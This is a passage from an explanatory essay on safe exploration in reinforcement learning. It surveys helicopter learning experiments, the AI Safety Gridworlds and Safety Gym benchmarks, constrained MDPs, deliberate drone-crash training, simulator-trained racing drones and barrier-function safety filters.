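García and Fernández used the 2009 task to study how far a learner can safely move away from a baseline policy. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, their program first copies the baseline by storing examples of states and the actions the baseline took in them. It then learns as follows:

1. Find the stored state closest to the present one.
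2. If it is close enough, take the stored action plus a small random change. If not, let the baseline policy fly.
3. At the end of the flight, update the stored examples only if the total reward was close to the best so far.

The size of the random changes, or noise, determines the risk. Unlike epsilon-greedy, this method usually tries actions close to ones that have already worked.

With zero, low or medium noise, the helicopter never crashed, but it flew poorly. At the medium level it lost 180 million points over 5,000 flights, still clearly better than the baseline, which would have lost about 390 million at its average rate. High noise reduced the loss to 76 million but caused a few crashes. Even more noise caused more crashes with no further benefit.

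Martín H. and de Lope's method, which won in 2009, lost slightly fewer points (71 million) but crashed significantly more often. It also began with safe policies and made small changes to them. Its crashes all came early in learning, while the crashes under high noise came later. With only one helicopter, an early crash is especially bad because the program hasn't yet learned to fly well.

The results also depended on the starting policy. When García and Fernández began with one that crashed occasionally, the program learned to fly just as well but crashed more often while learning. With a starting policy that crashed on nearly every flight, it improved but never flew well.

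Mitta and colleagues object that the method assumes nearby states are about equally safe, which may be false. A helicopter hovering a few centimetres from a power line is in almost the same state as one touching it. The competition simulator had no such obstacles, so these experiments couldn't reveal the problem.

### What a simulated crash leaves out

In the simulator, which had no ground, a crash meant crossing one of the numerical limits. The learner received a large but finite penalty, and then the next flight began. The 5,000 flights in García and Fernández's experiment would take a real helicopter 35 days of continuous flying. No part of the simulated helicopter could wear out or break, as the rotor head did on the Stanford helicopter.

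Because the penalty for a crash is finite, a program can make up for it by flying well later. *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Moldovan's doctoral thesis, explains why this approach fails when no restart is available. Average reward is a sensible goal if good and bad outcomes can even out over many attempts, but someone with one helicopter may get only one attempt. In the simulator, high noise scored about 104 million points more than medium noise despite the crashes, but medium noise would probably be the better choice for someone with a single real helicopter.

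## What has been tried since 2016, and do real aircraft still crash while learning?

Amodei and colleagues ended their discussion of safe exploration by asking for better tests, in the form of toy worlds with many different dangers, where a careless program would come to harm but a clever one could see the danger coming. They wrote that the helicopter competitions and the Mars rover simulation already did some of this, but that a program might just learn the quirks of one simulator. Researchers have since built such worlds, and others have taught real drones to fly, including one team that crashed its drone 11,500 times on purpose.

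### Islands and obstacle courses

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid worlds from DeepMind. In the safe exploration world, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal, moving one square at a time. If it steps into the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step, the program receives the robot's distance from the nearest water and should use this to keep the robot dry from the first episode onwards.

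Leike and colleagues trained two RL programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times. The distance reading didn't prevent this because neither algorithm could treat it as a limit. Rainbow used epsilon-greedy exploration and started with ε at 100%, so its first moves were all random. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so each run had at least 10,000 episodes. A hundred accidents may be a small share of those, but outside a simulator each one would destroy a robot.

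Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that only one of these worlds tested safe exploration. Their own set, Safety Gym, has 18 worlds in which simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The three robots are a simple one that slides over a flat surface, a car and a four-legged walker. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a program can't succeed by memorising it. This deals with part of the 2016 worry about quirks, although all 18 worlds share one physics simulator and none of the robots flies.

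### A limit on average cost

Ray and colleagues also proposed a standard way to state safety requirements, the constrained MDP. It is an ordinary MDP with a cost that the program measures separately from the reward. In Safety Gym, the cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 for every other step. The program looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

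Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode, J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is a limit that the designer chooses.

The older alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but the designer has to guess the right penalty. If it is too small, the program still takes unsafe steps, and if it is too large, the program may learn nothing. With a constrained MDP, the designer sets a limit d on the acceptable danger, and the program can work out the penalty itself. Lagrangian methods, one family of algorithms for doing this, maximise J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d). The program raises the penalty λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

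This still permits crashes, because the limit applies to an average. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. A policy that is safe for 39 episodes and unsafe at every step of the fortieth has an average cost of exactly 25, so it passes. A limit on a helicopter's average number of crashes would also permit a few, much as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee on average reward did. Setting d to zero would rule out crashes in theory, but no finite number of safe flights can prove that a policy's risk is zero. Researchers have also tried limiting other quantities, such as the probability of a high total cost or the average cost of the worst outcomes.

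The limit also applies to a policy, not to the process of learning it. A program could wreck a hundred helicopters while learning a policy that never crashes, and the final policy would still get a perfect safety score when tested. Ray and colleagues therefore report both the final policy's average cost per episode and the average cost per step over all of training. Even a low average over training can include many unsafe steps. They trained the two simpler robots for ten million steps each, so a program that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would have spent 250,000 of those steps doing something unsafe. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compared algorithms only by the final policy's reward and cost.

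Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard RL algorithm that ignored the costs, with a Lagrangian version of it. The Lagrangian version was safer, largely because it failed at the task. Averaged over the 18 worlds, its cost rate during training was about a quarter of PPO's, and its final policies came close to meeting the limit. But it earned only 24% as much reward as PPO, and almost none with the four-legged robot.

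OpenAI's release note *Safety Gym* (2019) describes an ideal in which a self-driving car learns to avoid accidents without having any. The algorithms in the benchmark couldn't do that. Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods with neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

Ray and colleagues also reject Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that an agent be able to return to where it started as a general definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The criticism is fair, but with a cost function, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. A cost that counted only collisions would have missed the strain that broke the Stanford helicopter's rotor head. Ray and colleagues suggest that programs could learn costs from human judgements, which would help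 with dangers that people can recognise.

### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (2017), Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta deliberately crashed a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone with four rotors and a protective hull. The drone took off and flew straight in a random direction until it hit something. Then it flew back to its starting point and tried another random direction, repeating this until a collision left it unable to recover. In 40 hours of flying at 20 indoor sites, it collided 11,500 times, or about once every 12.5 seconds.

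Gandhi and colleagues labelled the camera images from the start of each flight as safe for going forward and those from just before the collision as unsafe, and discarded the ones in between. They trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart. In later flights, the network rated the left part, the whole and the right part of each camera image for safety, and the drone flew on or turned towards the side rated safer.

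They argue that demonstrations can't supply this data, because human pilots don't fly into obstacles they can avoid. The recordings therefore contain no examples of what to avoid. A Stanford-style learner also lacks these examples, except for those from its own failed flights.

In tests, the drone flew much further before a collision than one that used a network to estimate distances from the image. In one office corridor it averaged 54 metres, compared with 14. It beat human pilots in two of the six test environments but was well behind them in the other four. Two of the six had also been training sites. With only five runs per method in each place, the comparison with the pilots is rough. The drone could already hover and steer when the experiment began, so it learned only which way to go, and its network was a classifier rather than an RL policy.

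Gandhi and colleagues call the cost of a catastrophic failure "negligible" because hulls are cheap and easy to replace. Most of the collisions were also survivable bumps. A helicopter that has to learn to stay in the air may be expensive to repair and may not survive its crashes.

### Crashing in the simulator

Drone racing has become the main test of learned flight at high speed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that learned to race in a simulator. It trained on 100 simulated drones at once for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Each crash carried a 5-point penalty and ended the episode.

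The real drone then flew three complete runs, totalling about 50 seconds, under the simulator-trained policy. Kaufmann and colleagues compared these flights with the simulator's predictions, added the differences to the simulator and trained for another 20 million steps. This resembles the Stanford procedure of flying the current best policy and correcting the model, but far more of the practice took place in simulation. The correction mattered, because in a separate simulated test, a racing policy trained under idealised conditions couldn't complete a single lap once the researchers added realistic errors in the drone's motion or position estimates.

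Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision, four with the opponent and four with a gate. So real aircraft still crashed, but during races, after the learning was over.

Newer racing drones need no retraining after real flights. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi and beat three human champions in a knockout contest, flying at up to 100 km/h with a single camera. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues trained its control networks entirely in simulation (*MonoRace*, 2026). They varied the simulated drone's properties at random, often by 40% or 50%, so that the real drone's properties would fall within the range the networks had trained on.

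They also report that, on real drones, their most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights and failed in the other five. They attribute most of its mishaps to development or hardware problems. A faster network completed five of seven flights and crashed in the other two, both times because violent manoeuvres had overloaded the accelerometer.

The simulator predicted lap times well but was much worse at predicting crashes. In simulation, all the networks succeeded about 90% of the time. Bahnam and colleagues explain that errors in estimating the drone's position from camera images caused some of the real crashes, and that the simulator didn't model those errors accurately.

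The drone also couldn't detect other drones, and it flew into one in a separate four-drone race. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to race other drones in simulated races against a varied set of opponents. Flying alone, the real drones finished all 13 time trials without a collision. When four raced together, they completed 91% of the course on average before finishing or crashing. In simulated races with eight drones, the average was 56%. A drone can now learn a fixed course in simulation and fly it reliably, but other aircraft are harder to simulate and avoid.

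### Learning in the air

Some drones do keep learning during real flights. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, start with a cautious policy and let the drone speed up as its model improves:

1. Before the first flight, train a policy in a simple model of the drone. This takes seconds.
2. Fly the policy and record what happens.
3. Train a neural network to predict the difference between the simple model and the real drone, and add it to the model.
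4. Improve the policy in the corrected model. Start each simulated flight from a state the real drone has just been in, and simulate only a short way ahead.
5. Speed up the planned route if the drone should still follow it closely enough, or slow it down if not. Return to step 2.

Simulating only a short way ahead keeps model errors from building up. This build-up is why Abbeel and Ng's bound includes the square of the horizon. Each round of learning takes about nine seconds on a computer on the ground. On a back-and-forth course, the drone's top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flight. It also adapted when the researchers clipped its propellers and loaded it with almost a third of its own weight.

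In the fifth step, the program adds a safety penalty that grows quickly once the predicted distance from the planned route exceeds a threshold (0.35 metres in the simulated tests). The penalty discourages large errors but doesn't forbid them, and the prediction depends on the learned model. Ren and colleagues report speeds and tracking errors but no count of crashes, so we can't tell from their results how risky the method is.

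Their drone tries speeds it has never flown before, but it doesn't seek out states where its model is uncertain. The model learns only from stable flight, and Ren and colleagues leave "safe active exploration" to future work. In this respect, their method resembles the exploitation policies of 2005 more than the safe exploration that Moldovan and Abbeel had in mind.

Other researchers put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that measures how far the drone is from danger. The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible while preventing h from falling too fast. Suppose h is the drone's height in metres, and the filter limits its descent speed to h metres per second. The drone may descend at 20 metres per second when it is 20 metres up, but at only 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres up, so it never reaches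 the ground. A real filter must also allow for the time the drone needs to slow down.

*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports no collisions in 300 simulated flights through random obstacles, using such a filter with a non-learning controller. In every failed flight, the drone stopped at the edge of an obstacle and stayed there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes how some learning methods avoid such deadlocks by letting the filter relax its rule when no safe action exists, but this weakens the safety guarantee.

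Filters have also worked outside the simulator. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy with a real-time filter flew a drone outdoors through dense vegetation, although the hardware kept it slower than in simulation.

A stricter option is to give the learner no unsafe choices. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the learner keeps a drone hovering by switching between controllers that the researchers certified in advance. Any policy it can learn is safe if the certification is right, but the learner can't discover a manoeuvre outside the approved set.

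Caution can also make a drone fly badly. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several methods on the task of flying a drone in a loop. Some were safe in every run but cut the loop short, because their backup policies could recover from too few states. After training, the backup policy could recover from 84% of states, up from 60%, and the drone followed the loop more closely. Koppejan and Whiteson's fallback policy had failed because it lacked this kind of training.

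### Has the example dated?

These results suggest an objection to the helicopter example, which is that an engineer teaching a small drone to fly today would have little reason to let it explore from scratch in the air. In 2005, a crash destroyed an aircraft that took time and money to replace. By 2017, researchers could crash a hobby drone thousands of times, and by 2023 a drone could do most of its learning in simulation in under an hour.

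For small drones, this objection is largely right. It is also consistent with the 2016 paper, in which Amodei and colleagues recommended exploring in simulation but expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. Ray and colleagues went further and predicted that researchers would move from simulators to real-world training, especially where machines interact with people. Drone racing has so far moved in the opposite direction. Geles and colleagues trained their drones only against simulated opponents, then raced them against a human champion without further training. There was one mid-air contact with the human's drone in five one-against-one races, and none in the races with three learned drones and one human.

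Simulators, however, contain only the dangers someone has put into them. On the Delft drones, camera cables bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference from other parts. In ten recorded flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images, and two of the flights ended in crashes. Bahnam and colleagues could design around the fault once they knew about it, but practice in the original simulator could not have revealed it. *On Your Own* (2025), another paper on drone racing, still lists safety and the transfer from simulation to reality among the field's open questions.

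The objection also assumes that the aircraft is cheap to replace, which is true of a 220-gram racing drone but not of a full-sized helicopter with people on board. Ray and colleagues note that exploration could also do real damage in power grids, and they extend the point to software. When a question-answering program explores by giving different answers about a medical emergency, a wrong answer can harm the person who asked, even though the program itself is easy to restore.
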